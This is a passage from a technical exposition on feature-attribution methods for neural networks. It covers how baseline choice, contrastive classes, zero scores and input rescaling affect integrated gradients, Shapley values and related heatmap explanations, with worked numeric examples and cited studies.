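|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple score | all zeros | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
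| Apple score minus orange score | all zeros | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Apple score | an orange | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Apple score minus orange score | an orange | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Either change removes the credit for being round. Only with both changes does the apple also get credit for *not* being orange in colour.

Shih and colleagues argue that changing the output is not enough. If the baseline is all zeros, the probability of "orange" stays close to zero along the whole line from the baseline to the photograph of an apple, so subtracting the scores for "orange" changes almost nothing. In their experiments with images of digits and everyday objects, the zero-baseline heatmaps barely changed from one alternative class to another. The argument depends on using probabilities, but the table uses raw scores, for which the subtraction works.

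GANMEX creates a baseline for each input and each alternative class. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Training also uses the classifier being explained, to judge the class of the generated images. Each baseline should look real, belong to the alternative class and differ as little as possible from the original. A good baseline for explaining why a handwritten digit is a 0 rather than a 6 keeps the C-shaped left side, erases the top right and closes the lower loop.

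Shih and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest and treating the four combinations as classes. If two classes share the object and differ in the scene, the scores should fall on the scene. They divided the average size of the scores in the shared area by the average in the area that differed, so a lower ratio is better. When only the scene differed, integrated gradients had a ratio of 2.44 with a zero baseline and 1.03 with GANMEX. When only the object differed, the ratios were 0.71 and 0.46.

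A ratio of 1.03 is a big improvement, but the shared object still got about as much credit per pixel as the scene. Averaging over real images from the alternative class brought the ratio down to 1.07 without training a generator, which took 5 to 24 hours on other, smaller images. The test is good evidence for choosing a baseline from the alternative class and weaker evidence for generating one.

Baselines like these can also make an explanation look better than it is. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers an ideal baseline for medical data, the patient's own data with only the disease removed, and proves that integrated gradients then gives non-zero scores only to the diseased parts. But this follows from xᵢ − bᵢ being zero everywhere else, so it holds for any smooth model. A hospital's label in the corner of a scan would be in both images,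 so it would score zero even if the classifier relied on it.

More recent work contrasts classes without changing the baseline. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, explained the difference between two classes' raw scores in a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. For each class, they found ten "concepts", which are recurring patterns in the network's internal activations. Their baseline was always the absence of all ten.

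The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and several important concepts raised the scores of both breeds and partly cancelled out. More of the concepts favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with it less. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing two concepts chosen by their scores moved the difference in the expected direction more than removing two at random. Visser and colleagues warn against relying on the exact sizes of the scores, because the concepts only approximately reproduce the activations.

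Explaining a class's probability instead of its raw score can also supply a contrast, because the probability depends on the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities for this reason, but the dependence helps someone who wants to know why the network chose this class over the others. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) confirms that gradients of the probability give a weighted contrast with the other classes.

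So one baseline can be enough if the alternative is another class and the user includes that class in the output being explained, but not if the alternative is another input. For example, a doctor may want to know why a classifier finds disease in this year's scan when it found none in last year's. The natural baseline is then last year's scan, which is not neutral.

### Checking scores against known equations

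Nobody knows the correct score for the Himalayas, so we can't check whether the temperature maps are right. The Lorenz-63 system allows such a check, so Higgs and colleagues used it to compare the three families of scores mentioned earlier. The system has three variables, and its path through their values traces two lobes. A network learned to forecast the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data.

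The equations give the exact slope of each forecast variable with respect to each starting variable. Higgs and colleagues used these slopes as the reference for sensitivity scores. They also put the slopes into the formulas for gradient × input and integrated gradients to get references for the other two families of scores.

Each family agreed best with its own reference. For the two families of contribution scores, the signs matched their own reference in 90–100% of cases and the other family's in 65–76%. The sizes of the scores showed a much clearer difference, with correlations of 0.86–0.99 with their own reference and 0.19–0.33 with the other. These correlations exclude one LRP rule, which discards negative contributions and matched its own reference less well. A researcher who checked only the signs might think the two families were roughly interchangeable.

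Higgs and colleagues also varied only the baseline. When they used the average state as the baseline for integrated gradients, the scores looked roughly alike in the two lobes. When they moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe, the scores were close to zero near that edge and grew towards the right lobe. They warn that an "important" variable may simply be the one that differs most from the baseline. When they drew the baselines for SHAP from real states close to each input, the pattern resembled that of the plain gradient, which makes sense because over a short enough distance a contribution is the slope times a small step.

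Surprisingly, Higgs and colleagues found that the scores agreed best with the equations between the lobes, where forecasting is harder because a small change in the starting state can send the path to the other side. They measured how much more strongly the system responds to a change in its most sensitive direction than in its least sensitive one. As this ratio rose, the errors in the scores fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors rose with the ratio, but the correlation was weak (0.23).

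Their explanation is that small errors grow slowly within a lobe, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. The fault then lies in what the network learned, not in the scores. The plain gradient, for example, gives the network's slopes exactly, but these differ from the slopes in the equations. The temperature network's small error is therefore weak evidence that its heatmaps show how the climate works. Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case because large climate models have no such exact reference.

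## Black pixels: what a score of zero means

On the temperature maps, a place at exactly 0°C scores zero against the all-zeros baseline, whatever its weight. So do black pixels in photographs when the baseline is a black image, which is a common choice. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all calculate a feature's score by multiplying its difference from the baseline value, xᵢ − bᵢ, by another factor. When that difference is zero, the score is zero, however much the model relies on the feature.

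Suppose a model's output includes the term 2x, where x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The pixel's score is then 2 × (x − b), where b is the baseline brightness.

| Pixel | Slope | Score, black baseline (0) | Score, mid-grey baseline (0.5) | Score, white baseline (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White (1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

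The slope is 2 throughout, yet the grey pixel's score can be positive, zero or negative. A negative score in this table doesn't mean that brightness lowers the output. It means that the pixel is darker than the baseline. (Many networks use rescaled pixels for which 0 is a shade of grey, so an all-zeros baseline isn't always black.)

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, ran integrated gradients with a black baseline on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. The network correctly recognised a killer whale, but the heatmap did not highlight the black parts of the animal. Changing the baseline to another single colour doesn't fix this, because pixels that match the baseline get no credit, even if they belong to the main object.

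They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, an all-zeros baseline gives that reading a score of zero.

Suppose the predicted risk falls in a straight line from 1 at a blood sugar of 0 to 0 at 70 mg/dL, and stays at 0 above that. With a baseline of 0, the dying patient scores 0 and a healthy patient at 90 scores −1. With a baseline of 90, they score 1 and 0. Both pairs of scores are correct for their baselines. The dying patient scores 0 with the first baseline because the predicted risk at a blood sugar of 0 is just as high, so there is no difference in risk to explain. The mistake was using 0 to represent missing information when it is a fatal reading.

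A baseline is supposed to give missing features no credit, as Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge. But a black pixel has a value of 0 whether it is empty background or part of a whale.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the black image as a baseline. They argue that people describe a picture relative to a black one, just as they measure a car's speed relative to the road unless they say otherwise. They concede that black isn't neutral for a network. The object detector DETR still drew boxes and assigned class scores when given a black image, so they use those outputs as the starting point for the explanation. This makes the comparison explicit, but a score of zero relative to black doesn't mean the black part of the whale is absent, just as a speed of zero relative to the road doesn't mean a car is absent.

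### Four causes of a zero

A feature can also score zero because the slope has vanished, because its effects cancel out, or because the model ignores it. The table gives an example of each, with a baseline of zero for every feature. The scores in the last two rows are for x₁.

| Cause | Model and input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
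| Value equals baseline | 2x at x = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope has vanished | min(x, 1) at x = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effects cancel | x₁(2x₂ − 1) at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model ignores feature | 3x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, adding x₁ before x₂ lowers the output by 1, and adding it after x₂ raises the output by 1. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero because the output's slope with respect to x₁ rises from −1 to 1 along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and its average is zero.

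Every method in the table gives zero when the model ignores the feature, but every method also gives zero in at least one other row. In this table, only the ignored feature scores zero on both the gradient and integrated gradients, but two zeros don't prove that a model ignores a feature. For the model x² at x = 0, both scores are zero, although the output depends on x everywhere else.

Occlusion can also give a feature a score of zero when another feature can replace it. If the output is the larger of two features and both equal 1, setting just one of them to zero leaves the output at 1, so each gets an occlusion score of zero. Their Shapley values are ½ each.

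### What a zero can prove

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask what a score of zero entitles anyone to conclude. Their term *null importance* means a precise statement of what it would be for a feature to be irrelevant. For a model's output, they define three such statements, from strongest to weakest:

- *Global*: the output does not depend on the feature at any input.
- *Local*: the output does not depend on the feature anywhere in some neighbourhood of the current input.
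- *Pointwise*: the slope is zero at the current input.

For a smooth enough model, each statement implies the next, but the reverse doesn't hold. The function min(x, 1) is flat near x = 3 but not everywhere, and x² has a slope of zero at x = 0 but isn't flat nearby.

Most attribution methods offer what Raskutti and colleagues call a one-way guarantee. If the model ignores a feature, the gradient and integrated gradients are both zero, but a zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. The safe conclusions are narrower:

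| Method | What a score of zero shows |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope is zero at this input |
| Gradient × input | The value is zero, or the slope is |
| Occlusion | Replacing this feature alone with its baseline value leaves the output unchanged |
| Integrated gradients | The feature is at its baseline value, or its slopes along the line average zero |
| Shapley value | The changes from adding the feature average zero |

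Even the one-way guarantee that unused features score zero depends on the version of a method. In the diabetes model described earlier, Shapley values based on the expected output given the known features were nonzero for features the model never used.

Raskutti and colleagues point out that cancellation is logically possible, which doesn't establish how often it happens. They know of no evidence that it is common for Shapley values based on interventions.

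Some measures can give a feature a score of zero even though the model uses it, because another feature carries the same information. Suppose that two features are always equal and the model computes ½x₁ + ½x₂. Both slopes are ½, so the model depends on both features. But a new model trained without x₁ could predict just as well by using x₂ alone. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), a measure of whole-model importance, compares the lowest achievable prediction error with and without a feature, so it would give each of these features a zero. That is a good reason to stop collecting one of them, but it doesn't show that the present model ignores that feature.

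SAGE, the Shapley method that divides up predictive performance, can err the other way. If x₁ influences x₂, x₂ influences x₃, and x₃ influences the outcome, then x₁ adds nothing to the prediction once x₃ is known. But SAGE averages over sets of features, and x₁ does improve the prediction in sets without x₂ and x₃, so it gets a non-zero score. In simulations of such chains, Raskutti and colleagues found that SAGE gave more importance to these unnecessary features than any other method they tried.

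They also compared methods on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took ten images of the digit 0 and a small trained network, choosing the five images with the highest predicted probability of the right class and the five with the lowest. For images that the network classified correctly, the gradient was close to zero almost everywhere, and so was gradient × input. Integrated gradients still gave a clear pattern, because the slopes were large partway along the line from the baseline. (Raskutti and colleagues standardised the scores before drawing the maps, so a zero on the maps is strictly an average score.)

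The network was so confident that small changes to the pixels no longer mattered, but someone who saw only the gradient maps might conclude that it wasn't using those pixels. Raskutti and colleagues blame saturation in the final layer, which suggests that the output scale is partly responsible. The slope of a probability p equals p(1 − p) times the slope of the log-odds. At p = 0.9999, that shrinks every slope by a factor of about 10,000, so the raw scores might well have had visible gradients. The test used ten images of a single digit, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

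### Circles and squares

Before their study of temperature maps, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) found zeros of this kind in a test with a known answer, described in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They generated 65-by-65-pixel pictures of circular and square frames with random sizes and positions. Pixels on a frame had the value 1 and all others 0. They trained a network on 450,000 pictures to decide which shape covered more pixels, and it was right on slightly more than 99% of 50,000 new ones.

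When the baseline is a blank picture, the correct explanation for the answer "squares" gives every pixel on a square frame a positive score, every pixel on a circular frame a negative score, and the background a score of zero. On the pictures that Mamalakis and colleagues examined closely, the scores from gradient × input, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 with this explanation. The best method, a combination of LRP rules, reached 0.8 to 0.9. An LRP rule that uses only positive signals reached 0.1 to 0.2, because it gave every frame the same sign.

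The background pixels were black and should have scored zero, so methods that always give black pixels a zero got them right automatically. Mamalakis and colleagues removed that advantage by subtracting 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1. They also adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and most LRP rules then gave the frames themselves a score of zero and highlighted only their outlines. The researchers called this problem "ignorant to zero input". The results were very similar when they trained a new network on the shifted pictures.

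Mamalakis and colleagues list integrated gradients as free of the problem in their summary table, but write in the text that it fails with a blank reference image. The two statements are compatible because the failure comes from the choice of baseline. They worked out the correct answer for the shifted pictures with a baseline of −1, the new background value, but left the baseline for integrated gradients at 0. With −1, every distance xᵢ − bᵢ and every slope would have been the same as before the shift, so the scores would have been the same too.

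Another of their examples is a model that adds up the cosines of its features. When every feature is 0, each one contributes cos 0 = 1 to the total, yet these methods score them all at zero. But a contribution of 1 also depends on a point of comparison, such as a feature value of π/2, where the cosine is 0. Compared with an input of all zeros, no feature has changed, so a score of zero is correct. Mamalakis and colleagues come close to saying this when they suggest reading such scores as explanations relative to a blank image.

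### Other ways to represent a missing pixel

Sturmfels and colleagues tried several replacements for the single-colour image, each based on a different assumption about what it means for a pixel to be absent.

One option is to set each pixel's baseline to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its value, so that no pixel can match its baseline. But the resulting baseline image is a high-contrast negative that contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. The scores also jump at the middle of the brightness range. With the model 2x, a pixel of brightness 0.49 gets a baseline of 1 and a score of −1.02, while a pixel of brightness 0.51 gets a baseline of 0 and a score of +1.02.

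Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline defines absence as a loss of detail. This is closer to what people mean by missing visual information, but it favours edges and fine texture. Pixels that look like their neighbours barely change when the image is blurred, so they get little attribution. The middle of a killer whale's large black flank stays black unless the blur is very wide, so the attribution map would still have a gap there.

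A random-noise baseline represents absence by giving each pixel an arbitrary brightness. Some pixels will match the photograph by chance and get scores near zero. The noise pixels are also independent of one another, whereas neighbouring pixels in real photographs are usually similar.

The same choice arises with other kinds of data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity, using two baselines. One is a recording of all zeros, which stands for no signal. The other is random noise that has the mean and variance of the training data but lacks its patterns over time.

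Sturmfels and colleagues also tried adding noise to the photograph itself and using the result as the baseline. The noise raises a pixel's value as often as it lowers it, so in a linear model the score averaged over many such baselines is zero for every pixel, whatever its weight. Cutting off values outside the valid range upsets this balance for very dark and very bright pixels. In a nonlinear model, the average score reflects the model's curvature, which is far from what most people would expect a contribution score to measure.

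Averaging works better when the baselines come from real data. *Expected gradients*, a method from Erion and colleagues, averages integrated gradients over a reference distribution D:

average of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b)

Here b is a random draw from D, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A program averages the product over many pairs of b and α. If D is the training data, an absent pixel is one whose value is unknown but could be that pixel's value in any other training image.

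In a linear model, averaging the scores over baselines drawn from the training images gives the same result as using the average training image as the baseline, so it only changes which pixel value always scores zero. If a pixel is black in half the training images and white in the other half, it scores zero when it is mid-grey.

In a nonlinear model, averaging the scores from several baselines can give a different result from using a single average baseline. Suppose the output is (x − 0.5)² and a pixel is grey, with x = 0.5. The output is 0 there and 0.25 at both black and white. The black and white baselines each give a score of −0.25, so their average is also −0.25, whereas a single mid-grey baseline would give zero. Similarly, if the training data for the blood-sugar model consisted of patients with readings above 70, the patient at 0 would get the full score of 1.

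Expected gradients has to sample baselines as well as points along each line, so it needs more samples than integrated gradients before the scores add up correctly. Sturmfels and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Using the average image as the baseline takes less computation, but Sarpong and Commey note that for ImageNet this image is a uniform grey, unlike any typical photograph.

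*FRInGe* instead defines absence in terms of the output, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. It changes the photograph step by step to move the network's prediction towards that state. Cui and Fan considered it almost impossible to find an input from a desired output, and *FRInGe* only approximates its target. Its scores explain the difference between the photograph and the final image, which is still a kind of baseline. A pixel that never changes along the way gets a score of zero.

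### Do tests show which baseline is best?

Sturmfels and colleagues compared their baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either the average value or a blurred version, and measured how quickly the raw score of the correct class fell, counting a faster fall as better. The training-image and uniform random noise baselines did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement pixels were also blurred.

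In a second test, they found the centre of mass of each heatmap and replaced a box of pixels around it in the image. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, which is also where the centre of mass of random noise falls.

Sturmfels and colleagues give several reasons to distrust their own tests. Replacing a pixel requires a value that stands for absence, and the choice of that value is what is in dispute. The blurred baseline did well when the replacements were also blurred, which suggests that a test may favour the baseline that resembles its replacements. Neighbouring pixels also reveal much of what a replaced pixel contained. The researchers gave every method 500 samples, although a single fixed baseline tends to need fewer samples than an average over many baselines, and they chose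 the strength of the blur and the noise somewhat arbitrarily.

The most serious objection is that a photograph with replaced pixels is unlike anything in the training data. The class score may fall because important information was removed or because the network responds badly to unfamiliar images. The same objection applies to integrated gradients, since the blends of baseline and photograph along its path are also unfamiliar images.

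Hooker and colleagues replace the pixels in the training images too, and then retrain the network. The altered images then resemble the training data, but the test measures what a new network can learn. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. An accurate attribution method gives all the credit to the first feature. When that feature is removed, the retrained model uses the second and does just as well, so the method scores poorly.

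Judging the heatmaps by eye is no safer. Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the answer, then trained a network to over 99% accuracy. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied on it. A simple edge detector produced attractive outlines of the digits instead, and a person judging by eye would probably have preferred those.

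Cui and Fan reject tests based on removing pixels and propose measuring how closely the scores account for the output they are meant to explain. This measure can expose a poor approximation, such as gradient × input on a saturated model, but it can't show which baseline to use. Integrated gradients is complete for every baseline, meaning its scores always sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

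Removal tests can still show how much the baseline matters. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the baseline for three methods on 500 ImageNet photographs and one network, ResNet18. They compared the results using DiffID, a measure where higher is better. It tracks the network's confidence as pixels are added in order of their scores and again as they are removed, then subtracts the second result from the first.

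| Method | All-zeros image | Average colour | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The guided version first changes the pixels with the smallest slopes. Kim and colleagues' spectral version adds the broad structure of the picture before the fine detail.

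Switching the baseline from the all-zeros image to a blurred photograph nearly doubles the result for ordinary integrated gradients. The baseline also affects how the methods compare. The spectral version leads the ordinary one by 0.189 with an all-zeros baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one, and the guided version comes first with the average colour. No single baseline is best for every method, since the blurred photograph gives ordinary integrated gradients its highest result and the spectral version its lowest. Kim and colleagues reasonably present the spectral version's small variation across baselines as a strength, but its advantage over ordinary integrated gradients in their main experiments was measured with the all-zeros image.

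The spectral version also shows that a black pixel can get a non-zero score against a black baseline. It adds the picture's components one at a time, so a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the picture can brighten and darken again in between. In a two-by-two picture with three white pixels and one black, the first component alone gives the black pixel a brightness of about 0.45, and the second brings it back to 0. If the slope stays the same throughout, the credit from the two changes cancels and the score is zero. If the slope changes, the pixel gets a non-zero score whose size and sign depend on the path the method takes from the baseline to the picture.

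## Celsius, Fahrenheit and shifted images: moving the zero

Suppose a model outputs half the temperature in degrees Celsius, so at 20°C it outputs 10. We can rewrite the model to accept Fahrenheit or kelvins without changing any prediction, but some of its attribution scores will change.

| | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 20 | 68 | 293.15 |
| Slope | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.5 |
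| Gradient × input | 10 | 18.9 | 146.6 |
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 283.15 |
| Contribution from that baseline | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The slope depends on the size of the unit. A Fahrenheit degree is 5/9 of a Celsius degree, so the output rises by 5/9 as much per degree Fahrenheit. A kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree, so the slope stays at 0.5.

Gradient × input depends on where the temperature scale has its zero. All three values are correct contributions for 20°C, but each is measured relative to a different temperature: 0°C, 0°F (about −17.8°C) or absolute zero. The contributions in the last row don't depend on the unit or the zero, because the baseline is the same temperature on every scale.

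The same holds for any conversion of the form cx + d. If the old slope is w, the new slope is w/c, and

gradient × input = (w/c)(cx + d) = wx + wd/c

contribution = (w/c)[(cx + d) − (cb + d)] = w(x − b)

If d = 0, gradient × input doesn't change either. Dollars and thousands of dollars have the same zero, so the investor's contributions were the same in both units.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on measuring search engine quality, explains that differences on such a scale are meaningful but ratios are not, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Between those two temperatures, gradient × input doubles from 5 to 10 when the input is in Celsius, but goes from 13.9 to 18.9 when it is in Fahrenheit. The increase is 5 on both scales.

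Sundararajan and Najmi made this into an axiom, *affine scale invariance*. If we convert both a feature and its baseline, and adjust the model to match, the scores must stay the same. Integrated gradients and the single-baseline Shapley value both satisfy the axiom. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved this property for a family of methods that includes both. The proof essentially repeats the cancellation of c and d above at every point on the path.

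The axiom covers one feature at a time, but people also recode several features together. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) extends it to groups, using a borrower's record of late payments as an example. Suppose a model computes 2x₁ + 5x₂, where x₁ counts slightly late payments and x₂ counts very late ones. For a borrower with three slightly late payments and one very late one, the contributions from zero are 6 and 5. If the lender replaces x₁ with t, the total number of late payments, the same model becomes 2t + 3x₂, and the contributions are 8 and 3. The borrower and the predictions are the same, and the group's total is still 11, but the score for very late payments has fallen from 5 to 3.

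### The same digits with a different zero

The zero point for pixel values is at least as arbitrary as Fahrenheit's. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) moved this zero to change heatmaps without changing what the network did. They proposed a requirement called *input invariance*, under which scores should stay the same when a transformation of the inputs makes no difference to the model.

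They trained a network on the MNIST digits, with pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and was right on 98.3% of test images. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, the same shift that Mamalakis and colleagues later used on circles and squares, so that black became −1 and white became 0. They built a second network to read the shifted images. The second network needed no training. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + β, where w is its list of weights and β its bias, so adding an image m to every input adds w·m to the result. Changing the bias cancels that out:

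β₂ = β₁ − w·m

All later layers then receive exactly the same signals as before, and the slopes with respect to the pixels are the same too.

For example, suppose a unit has weights of 2 and 3 and a bias of 1, and the pixels are 0.5 and 1. The unit computes 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. After the shift, the pixels are −0.5 and 0 and the bias is 6, so the unit still computes −1 + 0 + 6 = 5. But the gradient × input score changes from 1 to −1 for the first pixel and from 3 to 0 for the second, which is white.

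Kindermans and colleagues compared the heatmaps from the two networks:

| Method | Heatmap after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | same |
| Guided backpropagation, PatternNet | same |
| Gradient × input | different |
| LRP | different |
| Integrated gradients, all-zeros baseline | different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline at the darkest pixel value | same |
| PatternAttribution | same |

Guided backpropagation and PatternNet are methods for finding the patterns in an image that activate a network's units. Kindermans and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which averages a method's scores over noisy copies of the image. It passed when the method it averaged passed, and failed otherwise.

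The darkest pixel value worked as a baseline because it was looked up after the shift, when it had become −1. "The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" then broke that version of integrated gradients by adding a picture of a checkerboard to every digit instead of a uniform −1. The squares appeared in the heatmap. Of the attribution methods compared, only PatternAttribution, which some of the same researchers had developed, withstood this. It estimates its reference point from how the pixels vary with a unit's output across the data, and adding the same picture to every image doesn't change that variation.

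One can even choose what the heatmap will show. To give a pixel the gradient × input score s, add

m = s/slope − x

to that pixel in every image. With a slope of 2, a pixel value of 0.5 and a target score of 3, m is 1, and the new score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a hand-drawn cat as the target. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit would stay visible; without the limit, the heatmap would have shown only the cat. Gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline all showed a cat as part of the explanation for a digit. Anyone would notice the cat, but Kindermans and colleagues worry about sound and text, where a manipulated or merely mistaken explanation wouldn't stand out.

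### Moving the baseline too

An obvious reply is that the baseline has to move with the data. With an all-zeros baseline, the first network's scores are measured relative to a black picture and the second network's relative to a white one, so they differ. Converting the baseline would have fixed integrated gradients for the circles and squares, and adding m to the baseline does the same for any constant shift, including the cat. For the checkerboard, the converted black baseline is the checkerboard itself, so no single pixel value would work.

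I think this answers the objection, but only for someone who chose the baseline for what it represents. A black picture or a temperature of 10°C can be converted into any encoding. A user who left the baseline at zero because that was the software's default has nothing to convert, and the explanation then depends on a preprocessing step they may not know about. With gradient × input and LRP, the only way to measure from another baseline is to subtract it from the data and correct the biases, which is the same kind of shift Kindermans and colleagues used to expose the problem.

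This is a practical problem because researchers encode the same images differently. Ancona and colleagues scaled their MNIST digits from −1 for the background to 1 for the stroke, and used the same range for their colour photographs, so the zero baseline in their experiments was a mid-grey picture. The grey baseline helps explain the high integrated-gradients scores, described earlier, in the empty middle of a handwritten zero. With a black baseline, those pixels would have scored exactly zero. Ancona and colleagues also "removed" pixels by setting them to zero, which turned black pixels grey.

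Cui and Fan, defending the black baseline, describe it as the image with all pixel values at zero, which is true only if nobody has shifted the values. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of test cases for attribution methods, also uses zero by default because people typically consider it neutral. This is harmless in a test whose designers define what zero means, but it's a poor reason to use zero on someone else's data.

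Converting the baseline is also not enough if the new scale is a nonlinear function of the old one. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, the baseline is (1, 1) and the input is (4, 2). Integrated gradients gives 4.5 and 2.5. If the model takes the logarithms of the features instead and computes the same output, integrated gradients gives about 4.67 and 2.33, even with the baseline converted correctly. The scores change because the method follows a straight line from baseline to input, and a straight line in logarithms is a curve on the original scale. The single-baseline Shapley values are 4.5 and 2.5 on both scales, since they depend only on the outputs at combinations of the input and baseline values. Kindermans and colleagues warn that normalising the data can undo a constant shift but won't protect against every transformation.

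### Shifts in time

Even a sensible baseline can be in the wrong place for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) object to the usual all-zeros baseline because no living heart produces a flat line at zero. They had also rescaled their recordings to run from 0 to 1, so zero would have meant the lowest voltage rather than no voltage. They instead use a recording of the person sitting, since cardiologists compare a recording with one taken at rest.

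The "shift" in the title of Getnet and colleagues' paper is a shift in time. Two recordings rarely start at the same point in a heartbeat, and if the peaks in one line up with the flat stretches in the other, integrated gradients will give high scores to differences caused only by timing. Getnet and colleagues therefore slide the resting recording by up to one heartbeat. At each position, they multiply it by the target recording point by point and add up the products. They keep the position where the sum has the largest absolute value.

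Getnet and colleagues tested this on 54 people doing seven activities, from sitting to running, with a network that recognised the activity from the ECG about 98% of the time. The highest scores fell around the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the main spike of each beat. The spike, called the QRS complex, scored low for almost every activity. They find this plausible because exercise changes the spike least.

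The alignment may be part of the reason, though. The tall spikes probably dominate the sum of products, so the chosen position tends to put spike on top of spike, which makes xᵢ − bᵢ small there regardless of how the network uses the spikes. A single shift also can't line up every beat when the heart beats faster than at rest. Comparing the slopes at the spikes with those at the P and T waves would help separate what the network uses from what the alignment cancels.

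### The average as zero

For tables of numbers, many people avoid an arbitrary zero by *standardising* each feature, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. If the temperatures in the training data have a mean of 15°C and a standard deviation of 5°C, then 20°C becomes 1. The slope in the model from the start of this section becomes 2.5 per standard deviation. At 20°C, gradient × input is also 2.5, which is the contribution measured from 15°C.

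Standardising makes an all-zeros baseline mean "average in every feature", which is usually more sensible than 0°C. But the average, and therefore the score, depends on the dataset. In a warmer place with a mean of 25°C and the same spread, 20°C becomes −1 and its score is −2.5, although the model still computes half the Celsius temperature.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested how much such choices matter. They sort attribution methods into four groups:

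| Group | Examples | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | gradient, SmoothGrad | none |
| Fixed-reference | gradient × input, LRP | built in, usually zero |
| Reference-based | integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | a baseline the user chooses |
| Shapley-based | Deep SHAP, expected gradients | many baselines from the data |

They generated data in which the outcome was the sum of a separate effect for each feature, plus random noise. Because they had written the formula, they knew each feature's true effect in every case. They trained neural networks on the data and, for each feature, correlated a method's scores with the true effects across 1,000 test cases.

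The main simulation had 12 equally strong features and 200 repetitions. The effects of continuous features were linear, were piecewise linear, or had sudden jumps, and each feature's mean was between −2 and 2. Koenen and Wright either left these features unscaled, standardised them, or divided them by their largest absolute value. For categorical features, which had 4 or 12 levels, they tried four encodings: whole numbers, binary digits, one column per level (one-hot coding), and one-hot coding with one column left out.

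Shapley-based methods consistently correlated highly with the true effects, as did integrated gradients and DeepLIFT when the baseline was the mean. Gradient × input did nearly as well for linear and categorical effects but much worse for curved ones. With a zero baseline, results got worse when the features were not centred on zero, especially for complicated effects. Using the mean as the baseline fixed this. Overall, standardised numbers and one-hot categories gave the best results.

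It is a little surprising that the baseline mattered at all for integrated gradients. In a model that is a sum of separate effects, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, which doesn't change a correlation. The trained networks must have been only approximately additive, so a distant baseline brought in some of their errors.

The slopes failed this test. Their correlations with the true effects were scattered around zero for continuous features and were often negative for categorical ones. This was bound to happen with linear effects, because the true slope is the same in every case. Any variation in the network's slope is therefore error, and there is no reason for that error to follow the feature's value.

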